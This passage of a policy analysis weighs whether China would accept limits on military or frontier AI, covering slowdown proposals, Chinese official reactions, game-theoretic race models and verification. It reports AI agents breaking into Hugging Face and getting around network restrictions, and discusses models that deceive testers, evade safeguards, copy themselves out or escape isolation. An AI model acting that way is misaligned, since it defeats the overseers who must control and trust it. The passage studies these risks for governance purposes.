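American analysts expect little from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder. Sam Bresnick, who studied the Chinese defence journals, thought the realistic goal for November was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough either, but she thought even a modest agreement could be something to build on.

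Chinese commentators sound more hopeful and focus more on what the United States should do. Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University, told Global Times that officials should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, pointed to new American rules of 16 November that restrict Chinese access to advanced chips through foreign data centres. He said Washington had to take concrete steps to undo the damage. China Economic Net, a state-run site, likewise complained in a commentary on the dialogue that technology barriers raise costs and reduce the room for cooperation.

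These complaints suggest that China might ask for looser chip controls in exchange for a real limit on military AI. An American promise to give up the same weapon might not be enough, because Chinese officials could argue that the controls preserve an American lead in everything else. The Trump administration is tightening the controls. In the interview where he announced the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that the United States was cutting off remote access to better ones.

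## Whether Beijing would slow the development of the most capable AI

Nothing that Xi and Trump announced in 2026 would slow the development of frontier AI. A slowdown would be a much larger sacrifice than an incident channel, and it would also limit the PLA, which relies on commercial models. An American AI executive proposed a slowdown in September 2026, and the Chinese replies are the most direct evidence of how Beijing sees the idea.

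### The terms of the proposal

On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could otherwise take over the internet in six to twelve months, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

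He also wanted the United States to stay ahead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He thought these measures could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*.

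What China would lose depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose the best American model is a year ahead of the best Chinese one.

| Kind of slowdown | American lead | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop for a year | Stays at one year | A year in which it might have caught up |
| Both stop at a ceiling, the level of today's best American model | Disappears, because China can continue until it reaches the ceiling | The chance to overtake |
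| The United States slows a little and cuts off China's chips | Grows | Its present position and much of its chance to catch up |

Amodei's plan was closest to the last of these. A Chinese leader who feared AI could reject that plan and still accept one of the others.

### How China answered

When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The ministry added the next day that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone. Global Times, a party-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These replies concerned who should make the rules and whom those rules would hurt, and didn't settle whether China would slow down on equal terms.

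Leia Wang, of the Carnegie Endowment, interpreted the government's position as a refusal to slow AI development. She said Beijing saw a slowdown as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

Other Chinese writers took the danger more seriously but reached a similar conclusion. In a commentary for the business news site Yicai, Zheng Youde (2026) wrote that incidents such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face had turned loss of control from an abstract worry into something people could observe and test. But he argued that a few cases under test conditions could not justify a pause in all related research, and that governments should also consider the downsides of using AI too little. He found it odd that the American companies issuing the warnings kept building more powerful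 models, and suspected they might be using safety to protect their lead.

A later Global Times opinion article, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* (autumn 2026), was more open to a bargain. It insisted that China would not give up its right to develop advanced technologies, but it also endorsed a lesson from Cold War arms control, that each side should accept "reciprocal constraints". These positions are compatible if China would accept a limit that applied equally to the United States. The article proposed joint arrangements for reporting incidents and testing agents, which would require far smaller sacrifices than a slowdown.

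Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state security think tank, went further and proposed that China and the United States agree on shared terms for when developers should slow or halt the training of a model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, similarly wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would oblige them to slow down.

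The two governments could, for example, agree that training must stop if a model copies itself to outside servers during a test or deceives its testers. Neither country would have to slow down until one of its own models did one of these things. If American companies reached that point first, only they would have to stop, and China could catch up in the meantime. The terms would therefore suit the country that was behind, at least at first. The Americans would want proof that Chinese laboratories were running the same tests and reporting the results honestly.

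Liu's proposal would commit China only if Xi adopted it, and the government can later disown an idea that a think tank proposes. In September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in an article republished by Tsinghua CISS that Beijing had not yet set out a clear public agenda for the AI dialogue. Still, a proposal from within the security establishment shows that a Chinese expert can discuss stopping points publicly.

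### Scientists who would slow down and companies that might not

Some Chinese scientists want AI developers to be much more cautious. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in a paper he shared with CBS News that the danger of human extinction was growing by the day. In February 2026, a People's Daily commentator interviewed him about an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. China Daily published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline and a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

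Experts other than Zeng have also discussed the dangers of AI in the party's newspaper. In July, People's Daily interviewed Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, about AI's risks and China's responsibility for governing them, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese politics. On 1 October Science and Technology Daily, an official newspaper, asked in a headline whether AI development needed to slow down. The article responded to OpenAI's announcement that it had paused training its latest models after an agent got around network restrictions. Chinese editors evidently think they are allowed to raise the question of slowing down.

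These scientists could influence Chinese policy, because it doesn't all come from Xi. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites Sheehan's view that a "world of ideas" outside the leadership helps shape policy. On weapons and frontier AI, however, their influence would depend on whether the leaders wanted their advice.

It is less clear whether China's AI companies would slow down. Xiao Qian reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, have both spoken publicly about AGI and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. But a company can test its models thoroughly and still race to build them. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. That would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems,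 possibly faster than people can follow. Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea".

### Would fear of losing control make the party stop?

The strongest argument that China would hold back doesn't depend on any goodwill towards the rest of humanity. Max Tegmark, an American physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, made a version of it in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the American and Chinese governments would each restrain their own companies out of self-interest, because neither wants a machine to take over. In its full form the argument needs five premises:

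1. The Communist Party puts its own rule first.
2. Very capable AI would threaten that rule.
3. China's leaders believe this.
4. They would rather stop building such AI than try to master it.
5. The PLA would follow their decision.

There is good evidence that the party puts its rule first. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article listing six risks of AI. The first was AI "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (translated in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, took this as a signal that Beijing would never trade political security for an international safety agreement, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

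But a party that wants to stay in power also has to worry about foreign rivals. Chen warned that countries with an AI advantage might impose technology controls and "monopolize" industry standards, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). If weakness threatens the party's rule, the party could have a reason to build AI faster to protect that rule.

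Very capable AI that nobody could control would be as dangerous to Xi and the party as to anyone else. But if the AI obeyed him, it would help him look for signs of protest in private messages and supervise the generals he distrusts. The PLA is already asking suppliers for early versions of such tools. More capable AI could therefore strengthen the party for years before it became a danger. Nobody knows at what point that would happen, so leaders who enjoyed the benefits might keep developing it for too long.

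Evidence that China's leaders believe in the danger has grown in 2026. Xi warned of a "loss of control" of AI in June, and in July and again in Washington he called on countries to keep it under human control. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

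In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Brookings researcher Kyle Chan gives the best reason to doubt that Beijing would slow down. He thinks Chinese companies and policymakers believe runaway AI self-improvement is a long way off, partly because China has less computing power. Officials worry more about fake videos of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and social unrest. "So why would the Chinese agree to a slowdown," Chan asks, if they don't expect a crisis soon?

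Chen's article supports Chan's interpretation. Chen worried mainly about people using AI against China. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and he expected cybersecurity to become a matter of "AI versus AI". If an American model could find a hidden flaw in the software of a Chinese power grid, one remedy would be a Chinese model good enough to find it first. A security minister who thinks this way has a reason to want better Chinese models as soon as possible, even though he is frightened of AI.

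Advocates also select evidence that supports their case. MIRI, an American institute that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, collects encouraging Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). One is Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework on AI "as soon as possible". Such a framework could limit frontier training, or it could only give China more say over standards.

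The weakest premise is that the leaders would rather stop than try to master AI. Lianhe Zaobao's *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？* (2026) reports that Chinese officials often compare safety rules to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster with confidence. The party's experience with the internet encourages this attitude. Many foreigners expected free information to weaken its rule, but the party built a censorship system and kept most of the economic benefits. Lin Chin-fu, a law professor in Taiwan, told the newspaper that such successes had strengthened Beijing's confidence that it could manage AI as well.

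That confidence could be misplaced. Censors can delete a post after it appears, but developers who lose control of a very capable AI may not get a second chance. The argument from party control would be much stronger if Chinese leaders concluded that AI differs from the internet in this way, but nothing they have said in public shows that they have.

The PLA would probably obey an order from Xi to stop, since he has removed the generals best placed to object. It's more doubtful that he would give the order. He could stop civilian companies from training the most capable models but let a military laboratory continue in secret, on the theory that the military is more trustworthy. This would be difficult, because the PLA depends on civilian companies for its best models, but foreigners would see Chinese restraint and might not detect the military programme for some time.

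### Would fear of falling behind keep China going?

The opposing argument has powerful supporters in Washington. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that nobody could verify a Chinese promise, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Trump said that slowing down could let China overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that the United States would lose the race if it regulated hastily. All three assume that Chinese leaders would refuse a slowdown or cheat on it because they treat AI as a national priority, fear falling behind and see a chance to overtake.

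AI is a priority for Beijing. Shen and Dong (2026), researchers at Renmin University in Beijing, wrote in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* that a country's ability to seize the opportunity of AI will directly determine its place in future global competition. Xi told the Politburo much the same in April 2025 when he spoke of winning superiority. But a government can prioritize a technology without wanting the most dangerous version of it. Shen and Dong also called for healthy competition and more cooperation with the United States.

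Fear of falling behind is just as well documented. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that Chen wanted China to be able to compete militarily with the United States, and that he cited the use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran as a sign of how fast warfare was changing. Chan reports that Chinese AI companies are trying to move faster to close the gap. This fear makes China very unlikely to slow down alone, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a mutual slowdown, which would hold back the Americans too.

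China's chance of overtaking the United States is harder to assess. Shen and Dong's title puts the gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7%, but such figures depend on which tests one chooses, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in what they can do. If the gap is that small, China would lose little by accepting a freeze, since its models would stay almost level with the American ones. But it might also expect to be ahead within a year, so Chinese officials who agree on the figure could still disagree about a freeze.

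Sacks is right that verification would be difficult. That gives Americans a reason to distrust a Chinese promise, but it doesn't show that China would refuse to make one. He also goes too far in claiming that China had already rejected a slowdown, because Beijing was responding to a plan that would have widened the American lead. He opposes new limits on American companies, so he has a reason to present China's position as final. American officials have not tested that position by offering Beijing an equal limit on frontier training.

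Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, told Lianhe Zaobao that the two countries agree that safety matters but disagree about how it relates to development and who defines the rules. He would begin with limited risks that both sides want to avoid and can verify. Simon Chesterman, who works on AI governance at the National University of Singapore, wants rules based on what a model can do, not where it was made, with independent checks on both sides. An offer on those terms would test Sacks's claim better than Amodei's offer did.

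### What China's own rules have delayed

Chinese leaders could also show restraint at home without a treaty, and China has many rules on AI. Chan writes that companies must register most new public-facing models with the government and pass a series of tests before release. They must also label AI-generated content and limit how humanlike their chatbots are.

These rules delayed products in at least one case. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots while the government finished its rules on generative AI, and they got permission to launch only after the rules took effect that August. They lost months in an important new market, while their American competitors didn't have to wait. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022.

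That was a real and unilateral sacrifice, but its main purpose was political control. The government wanted to know what chatbots would say before the public could use them, and it didn't stop companies from training their models in the meantime. The case is good evidence for the first premise of Tegmark's argument, that the party will accept a commercial cost to protect its rule, but it gives little reason to think the party would stop companies from building a more capable model in private.

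China's newer guidance comes closer to addressing the dangers that worry Amodei. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which succeeded the 2025 edition, warns that AI might improve itself at a speed and in a direction beyond human control. According to Zheng, it also covers models that acquire resources without permission, get around safeguards, deceive their testers or break out of isolation. Companies would grade each risk by the model's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use, and low-risk projects would have room to experiment. As Zheng describes them, these measures manage development but set no point at which training must stop.

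In February 2025 China launched a body that it describes as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts development before safety.

There is no public evidence that any of these rules bind the PLA. The 2023 rules apply to services for the public in China and exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. If DeepSeek released a model to the public and a contractor adapted it to recommend targets to a commander, the original would have to be registered and tested, but the contractor's version would not, because the public could not use it. Testing the original would also reveal little about its use in war, since a model that gives approved answers about Tiananmen Square could still mistake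 a fishing boat for a frigate.

A published rule that military models must pass the same tests for deception and escape as civilian ones would be real progress, and the PLA wouldn't have to reveal how its models work.

Some Chinese AI companies have progressed more slowly than they wanted because the American government limits their access to advanced chips, so their slowdown wasn't voluntary. OpenAI's pause in September was voluntary, at least in form. No Chinese developer is known to have stopped training a frontier model for fear of losing control of it.

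### Everyday use or superintelligence

China's main national strategy for AI is to use it widely. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the "AI Plus" initiative as a plan to spread AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. By mid-2026, more than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications. Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) contrasts America's pursuit of frontier AI with China's effort to scale up applications quickly. According to a project manager at Concordia AI, Chinese policymakers tend to think of AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine.

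If China's leaders have no plan to build superintelligence, they could promise not to build it and give up very little. The promise would resemble the one Xi made in Lima about nuclear launch. It also wouldn't affect most of what the PLA is buying, because software can recognize a submarine or merge radar data without being more intelligent than people.

But the two goals overlap. AI Plus also covers automated research and engineering, which could help developers build stronger models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with the head of Concordia AI, describes both countries' AI companies as pursuing much the same goals. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Rong and Hu's essay shows that at least some PLA thinkers take AGI seriously too. A Chinese company trying to build better products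 for ordinary customers could end up with a model that the PLA considered decisive.

Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said American companies may have sensed risks that Chinese developers haven't, and that Chinese companies may not see them until they get closer to the American level. If he is right, Chinese leaders will find warnings about these risks most convincing when their own companies are close to building the most capable AI, which is also when they would give up the most by stopping.

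## What arms-race models say a rival will give up

If Xu is right, the danger of a race and the temptation to win it will grow together. Game theorists have modeled how rivals choose in that position. The models show which beliefs would lead Xi to race, to stop if the Americans did, or to stop regardless, though they can't show what he wants.

### A race in numbers

Suppose China and the United States can each race to build a very powerful military AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0 points. If only one races, it gains 4 points and the other loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing can also lead to a disaster that takes 100 points from both countries, no matter which one caused it. The probability of disaster is *r* if one country races and 2*r* if both do.

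These are China's average results:

| China | United States | Formula | *r* = 1% | *r* = 5% | *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 − 100*r* | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| Holds back | Races | −6 − 100*r* | −7 | −11 | −16 |
| Races | Races | −200*r* | −2 | −10 | −20 |

At 5%, for example, China would gain 4 points by racing alone but lose an average of 5 from the disaster, for a net score of −1. The American results are the same with the roles reversed.

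When *r* is 1%, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. China does better by racing, whatever the Americans do. It gets 3 instead of 0 if they hold back, and −2 instead of −7 if they race. The Americans face the same choice, so both race and end up with −2, although both could have had 0 by holding back.

When *r* is 5%, China does best by matching what the United States does. If the United States holds back, China gets 0 by holding back too and −1 by racing. If the United States races, China gets −10 by racing too and −11 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because both countries prefer that neither races, but each will race if it doubts the other will hold back.

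When *r* is 10%, China does best to hold back even if the Americans race, since −16 is bad but −20 is worse.

Below 4%, China would refuse any limit it could escape, because the lead is worth more to it than avoiding the extra danger from racing alone. Between 4% and 6%, that danger outweighs the lead but is still not as bad as being left behind, so China would hold back if its rival did too. Above 6%, the danger is worse than being left behind, and China would hold back even if its rival did not.

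The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. With other numbers, the middle range can disappear. If a country gained 8 points by racing alone, then between 6% and 8% each country would race only if the other held back, so American restraint would encourage China to race.

Leaders act on their own estimate of *r*. If the true risk were 10% but Xi put it at 1%, he would race. Chan reports that Chinese policymakers think runaway AI is a long way off, which suggests that their estimate is low for now. Each leader also has to guess the other's estimate. If Xi put the risk at 5% but thought Trump put it at 1%, he would expect the Americans to race and would do the same.

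### Private risk, hidden cheating and a country that is behind

If a disaster hurts only the country whose AI caused it, the changes still come at 4% and 6%, because racing adds the same danger to the country that races. But an agreement is worth less. At 5%, ending a race between the two countries would save each of them only 5 points, compared with 10 if a disaster hurt both.

China could also reduce a private risk without an agreement. If its engineers tested a weapon until *r* fell from 5% to 1%, racing would become its best choice whatever the Americans did. Many of the PLA writers who complain about unreliable AI want this kind of improvement. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of competing AI developers, those who skip precautions work faster and bear the risk alone. The assumption that they bear it alone fits a drone that fires on its own side better than it fits loss of control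 over a very capable AI.

Hidden cheating matters most when leaders think the danger is small. Suppose both countries have agreed to hold back and *r* is 1%. China gains 3 points by racing secretly if nobody notices, but loses 2 if the Americans notice at once and race too. It therefore does better by keeping its word only if the chance of detection is above 60%. When *r* is 3%, undetected cheating gains 1 point and detected cheating loses 6, so a detection chance of about 14% is enough.

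At a 5% risk, neither country would want to cheat, but each might suspect that the other thought the risk was lower. With these numbers, China should hold back only if it thinks the Americans are more likely than not to do the same. Inspectors could give China that confidence, even if neither country was cheating.

A mutual halt would be worth less to China if it preserved an American lead. Suppose China got −3 from the halt instead of 0. At 5%, it would then race even if the Americans stopped, because racing would give it −1. To accept the halt, it would need a concession worth more than 2 points, such as looser chip controls.

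A country with no hope of catching up might give up the race, because racing would only add to the danger. The temptation to race is strongest for a country close enough to overtake the leader, which is how McGuire described China.

### Why knowing more can make a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

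The teams also feel some "enmity" towards one another, measured from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore falls if a team comes to like its rival better or to fear disaster more. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the disaster hurts every team equally, so this is a model of shared risk.

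For two teams whose abilities can differ by as much as their safety levels, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

More teams usually make things worse. With five teams, maximum enmity and no knowledge of ability, the probability rises from 50% to 80%.

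Strangely, the race in the model is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Teams that know they are nearly level cut their precautions to get ahead, but without that knowledge they can't tell whether a small cut would be enough. If the arms-race model is right, news like Shen and Dong's claim that the best American and Chinese AI models are only 2.7% apart makes both countries more careless.

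The model has no treaties, though, and no team can stop and watch what the others do. It shows how much safety competitors would sacrifice once they had decided to race, but it doesn't address whether China would agree to stop.

### Whether self-interest could stop a race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival without fear of retaliation. The second is that governments are rational, know this, and care most about their own survival.

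They argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack before the AI was ready. An AI that could defeat a superpower's army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn to control it. Even a controllable superintelligence would give a few people enough power to end American democracy.

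Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Because that threshold is so low, they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. Their optimism depends on mutual restraint being far better than a race. In the worked example at 5%, a country needed better than even odds that its rival would hold back.

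They also describe a case in which a rational government would build superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think China building it would be as bad as losing control, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. A Chinese leader who thought American domination was as bad as an AI takeover could make the same calculation.

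The argument also requires Chinese leaders to believe that superintelligence is coming and would be decisive. If they don't, they have less reason to race, but also less reason to accept foreign inspectors in order to prevent a race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine how bad a catastrophe would have to seem for a country to stop racing. In their model, each of two countries either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. The researchers set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

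If the countries are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and a small lead matters a great deal, both countries in the model race when the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6 on the model's scale. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. The thresholds fall if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if it is less certain what it takes to build superintelligence.

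The results differ when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader pauses, whatever its rival does, once the harm from a catastrophe passes about 1.4 in the model, but the country behind keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival tries to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

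Fear of catastrophe is less likely to deter the trailing country because racing helps it so much. If the leading country has paused, racing raises the trailing country's chance of winning from 12% to 38% and adds less than 6% to the risk of catastrophe. If China is behind, a unilateral American pause could encourage it to speed up, even if its leaders had some fear of losing control.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about a pause than this result might suggest, because they think fear of AI is growing. But most of their evidence comes from Western scientists, American opinion polls and Western governments, so it is little help in judging Xi. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. Their "pause" is also milder than a ban, since somebody still builds superintelligence once it can be done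 safely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that competitors may race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The worked example gives a similar result if a single uncontrollable AI is enough to ruin everyone, so that the probability of disaster is *r* whether one country races or both do. If the Americans race, China can then avoid losing 6 points by racing too, without adding to the risk, so it will try to keep up however terrible the disaster would be.

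The two conclusions differ mainly over how much danger a country adds by racing. A Chinese leader who thinks the Americans may destroy the world anyway has little reason to stop alone, but he can still have a strong reason to agree that both countries should stop.

### Whether either side would believe a promise

The trust dilemma also arises later, once one country has won the race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. They don't claim that such power is possible, but they worry that a frightened rival might start a war to keep the United States from gaining it.

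Most ordinary signals of good faith would fail. If the United States spent a large sum on a gesture to reassure China, China could not tell whether the American government was peaceful or aggressive. A peaceful government might spend the money to avoid a war, but so might an aggressive one, because it would need peace until its AI was ready. A public promise has the same weakness, since a country that no longer needed other countries would care less about its reputation. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose an election before it had to keep its word.

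Patell and Guest are more hopeful about arrangements that would penalize a betrayal or prevent it. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise, or it could build AI that refused to help attack another country's sovereignty. But the assets would have to be worth more than world domination, and nobody knows how to make an AI refuse reliably.

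But they think a package of partial assurances might be enough to prevent a war if rivals are unsure whether such a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would get it or use it.

This applies to Chinese promises too. If China accepted limits while it was weaker, an American president would have to ask whether it would still observe them after it caught up. Neither country has an independent court that could make its leader keep such a promise to the other.

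### How China reacts to American conduct

The models would be more useful if there were good evidence on whether China copies American restraint. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* examined 58 journal articles from 2016–2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These experts often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research and spend more on intelligent weapons. They also tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes by relying on old or inaccurate projections. CSET compared this to the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

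Such a mistake can prolong a race. Suppose that in the worked example China believed it would lose 12 points, instead of 6, if it were left behind. It would then match American racing at any *r* below 12%. At 10%, it would race if America did, whereas with an accurate estimate it would hold back. More accurate information about American weapons might therefore calm Chinese planners. *Racing to the Precipice* finds the opposite, that better information makes competitors less careful, but in its model nobody starts with a false belief that they are far behind.

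The articles are weaker evidence of what China would do if the gap closed, since an expert who wants funding might call an American slowdown a chance to overtake. CSET found it "unclear" whether or how far China would hold back if the United States did. It still advised American commanders to avoid racing, and to think carefully about systems such as software that autonomously tracks China's mobile missile launchers. China might see such software as preparation for a first strike, and the United States could be safer without it even if China offered nothing in return.

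In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue, without a formal model, that the United States could provoke a race that China has not yet joined. The three risks are that a rival wins, that the race leads to war, and that people lose control of the AI. They see no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they warn that China may feel forced to compete if Americans keep describing AI as a race.

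Their evidence on China is mostly its public statements and actions, which would not reveal a secret military programme. Chan also reports that Chinese companies are already trying to close the gap. Still, if China isn't yet committed to building superintelligence, an agreement might be easier now than after a race has begun.

Export controls on chips are the main way the United States tries to slow China down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that a country that races has two priorities, slowing a competitor's frontier AI and refusing to slow its own. Controls can have other purposes, such as keeping chips out of weapons, but Chinese planners may not believe that.

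The CSET study recommended both restraint and tighter controls. It found that the PLA's main obstacles included a shortage of advanced chips, limited data, and too few people with the right skills and security clearances, and it recommended that Washington make all three worse. Its sample ends in 2020, so it can't show how China reacted to the 2022 controls on advanced chips.

In theory, controls reduce China's reward for racing, because they make it less likely to win, but they also make it more afraid of being left behind. Suppose they cut China's gain from racing alone from 4 points to 2 and raised its loss from being left behind from 6 to 8. China would then copy the Americans at any *r* between 2% and 8%, a much wider range than before. It would be more likely to stop if the Americans held back, but also more likely to race if they raced.

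This leaves out the complaint that a halt would preserve an American lead. Tighter controls would strengthen that complaint unless Washington offered to relax them in return for a limit.

There is some evidence for each effect. The controls have caused shortages for the PLA, but they have also given it a reason to buy Chinese hardware, which will make future controls less effective. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, though the controls may have made that goal more urgent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US has repeatedly loosened the rules, such as by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, and conclude that it hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race. The US has since tightened the rules again. No one has shown whether the controls have made China's leaders more or less willing to accept a limit on military AI.

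### What inspectors could see

To verify a limit, inspectors would have to check the AI that each country declared, look for AI that it had not declared, and return often enough to notice changes. How hard this is depends on the limit:

| Limit | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training of models above an agreed size | Large data centres, their electricity use and their chips | Training spread over several sites; better methods that need fewer chips |
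| No model with a certain dangerous ability | The declared model, by testing it | A second model; later training that restores the ability |
| A person must approve every drone attack | Drones in an exercise | Different software that engineers install afterwards |
| No unchecked AI alarms in nuclear early warning | Computers and procedures in the warning centre, if they could get in | A hidden automatic mode; officers who approve every alarm without looking |

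The first limit is the easiest to verify because outsiders can detect much of the evidence from a distance, as they can with large nuclear tests. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which outsiders can photograph by satellite without anyone's permission. Outside auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips could provide more evidence.

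But a satellite can show that a data centre exists without showing what its chips are doing. A company could train a translation model and a model for cyberattacks in the same building. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian work because of its size, although they accept this could change if developers learned to train across many sites or with far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues think better methods will probably let developers eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting large data centres might therefore work for some years and then fail.

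The other three limits concern AI that can run on a few chips in a single room, so inspectors would have to see it up close.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that countries could agree on arms control for AI in general. They draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that a technology is easiest to limit when its military version looks different from its civilian one and when neither the armed forces nor the economy uses it widely. Military AI meets neither condition, because it can share most of its code with civilian software and armies want it for uses ranging from logistics to missiles.

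The second difficulty is that inspections can endanger the country that admits them. If American inspectors examined a Chinese drone to check that a person had to approve its attacks, they might also learn how far its sensors could see and how to jam its radio. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a country is keeping its word, but not so much that a rival could use the information to defeat that country. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman also use, call this problem the main reason arms control is so rare.

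Countries could reduce the problem by keeping what they want to inspect separate from what they want to hide. Katzke and Futerman suggest housing the computers that train the largest models apart from those that run military AI. Separating a drone's approval software from the rest of the drone would be much harder.

Software is also easy to change. Inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of a drone's program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it at the next visit. They would still have to be sure that the drone was running the program they had checked. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. A model that passed an inspection could therefore be altered within days to help plan an attack.

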